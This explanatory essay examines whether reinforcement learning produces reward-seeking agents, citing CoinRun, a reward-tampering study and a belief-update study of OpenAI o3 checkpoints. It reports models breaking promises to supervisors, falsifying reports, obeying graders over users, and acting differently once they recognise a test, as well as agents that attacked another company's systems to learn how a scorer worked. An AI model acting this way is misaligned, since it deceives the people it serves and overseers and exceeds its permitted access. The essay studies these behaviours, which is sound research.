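Turner and Byrnes use people as evidence that learning from reward needn't produce reward-seekers. Critics doubt the comparison because the brain does much more than learn from reward. For example, people's fear of death and hopes for their children are hard to explain as the result of simple rewards. Defenders reply that a reinforcement-learning program also has parts that don't learn from reward, such as a model trained to predict what the agent will observe next. They concede that the human example supports only the weaker claim that agents won't *necessarily* pursue reward.

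Another objection is that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfect simulated experiences. On this view, they refuse because they estimate future reward crudely, and the vivid thought of abandoning their families outweighs everything else. A more capable planner would estimate future reward more accurately and come closer to maximising it.

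de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a reason why better reasoning might have the opposite effect. He proposes that the brain's reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, much as the light reaching the eye is evidence about distance. What a person aims at is the hidden quantity. A signal produced by artificial means is then like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it came from can disregard it. Reasoning can also change a value directly, as when a person who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

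TD learning still finds the right values in this scheme if the signal is correct on average, at least when the values are stored in a table. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sugar is rewarding but the hidden quantity is healthy eating.

This explains why many people resist direct stimulation. It is less reassuring about current programs, because the standard update rules have no way to check whether a reward is mistaken. If someone adds 1 to the counter by hand, Q-learning raises its estimate just as it would if the agent had earned the reward by doing the task. For the explanation to apply to an agent, a designer would have to build it to treat the reward as a possibly mistaken observation.

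### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments can tell some of these aims apart by separating things that always occurred together in training. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running to that end when the coin was somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong thing.

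The two-weight value function can do the same. Suppose x₁ stands for the end of the level and x₂ for the coin, and the network responds twice as strongly to the end, so x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1 when the agent reaches both. With a small step size, training settles at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, which gives the correct total of 1. The end without the coin is then valued at 0.8 and the coin elsewhere at only 0.2, although their true values are now 0 and 1. The reward rule was correct, but the training levels contained no evidence that these learned values were wrong.

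CoinRun shows that an agent can get full reward in training without learning to pursue the object that the reward was for. It is weaker evidence about whether agents pursue reward itself, because an agent that cared only about reward, but had always found it at the end of the level, would also run there. That explanation is far-fetched for a small game-playing network, which has no obvious reason to represent reward, but more plausible for a language model.

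### Tampering with the reward

In the 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic tried to lead its Claude models step by step towards modifying their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this low rate in favour of his prediction, since the reward was clearly open to abuse.

A successful change to the reward function is good evidence that a model will interfere with the signal, at least in that setting. The low rate of tampering is harder to interpret. A model may leave the function alone because it doesn't care about reward, doesn't notice the opportunity, or expects someone to object. Turner points out that the study tests only tampering, and that an agent could choose all its actions to get reward without ever changing the reward function.

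### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tests for that kind of reward-seeking. It defines a reward-seeker as a model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. As in CoinRun, the method separates two things that usually go together, here the grader's preferences and those of the people the model is supposed to serve.

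One test trains two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while in the other set these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI responds to these preferences, so the model can't imitate an example. Both copies then do the same tasks. If each copy follows the preference its documents attribute to the grader, the model is favouring the grader over users.

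Giving the two parties opposite preferences was essential. When the documents described only one party's preferences, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users would have looked like a reward-seeker.

The clearest result comes from two saved copies (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needs to complete its programming task. Invented documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more.

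| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. So most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The late model may have already assumed that only finishing the task counts. The difference between the checkpoints was similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify official reports.

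Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style at four points in the same run. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. Models trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

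To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. An unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could also have favoured one party.

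This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a language model more attentive to its grader. It separates serving the grader from serving users or developers, which CoinRun and the tampering study could not do. But it doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its values, because both motives would produce the same shift.

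It also doesn't meet Turner's conditions. His test requires a model to give up the task for the reward, but a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a programming task gets both. In a transcript that comes closer, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones, and it disobeyed the user to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The model also didn't try to change the grader.

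### What a model's reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about graders. In tests designed to bring this out, the two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Because the actions were more common than the discussion, reading the reasoning alone would miss some cases.

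When a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, its meaning is also ambiguous. Turner suggests that it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, treating reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for its own sake.

Measurements inside the network can help with the first two. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests the representation helped the model earn reward and was not just a habit of speech, but it doesn't show whether reward was the model's final goal.

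Testing gets harder as models learn to recognise tests. In some transcripts, a model noticed the conflict between grader and user, and sided with the user because it concluded that the evaluators wanted it to. Its answer looked like loyalty to the user, but its stated aim was to satisfy the evaluators. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs through training instead of just stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

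Evidence from outside controlled experiments is even harder to interpret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during an evaluation in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys. An agent that only wanted correct answers would have little use for details of the scorer, so this suggests the agents wanted to pass. But an agent might want to pass because it values the score, because training has made it persistent at whatever task it receives, or because it expects some later benefit.

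METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that the agents were often unreliable. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.
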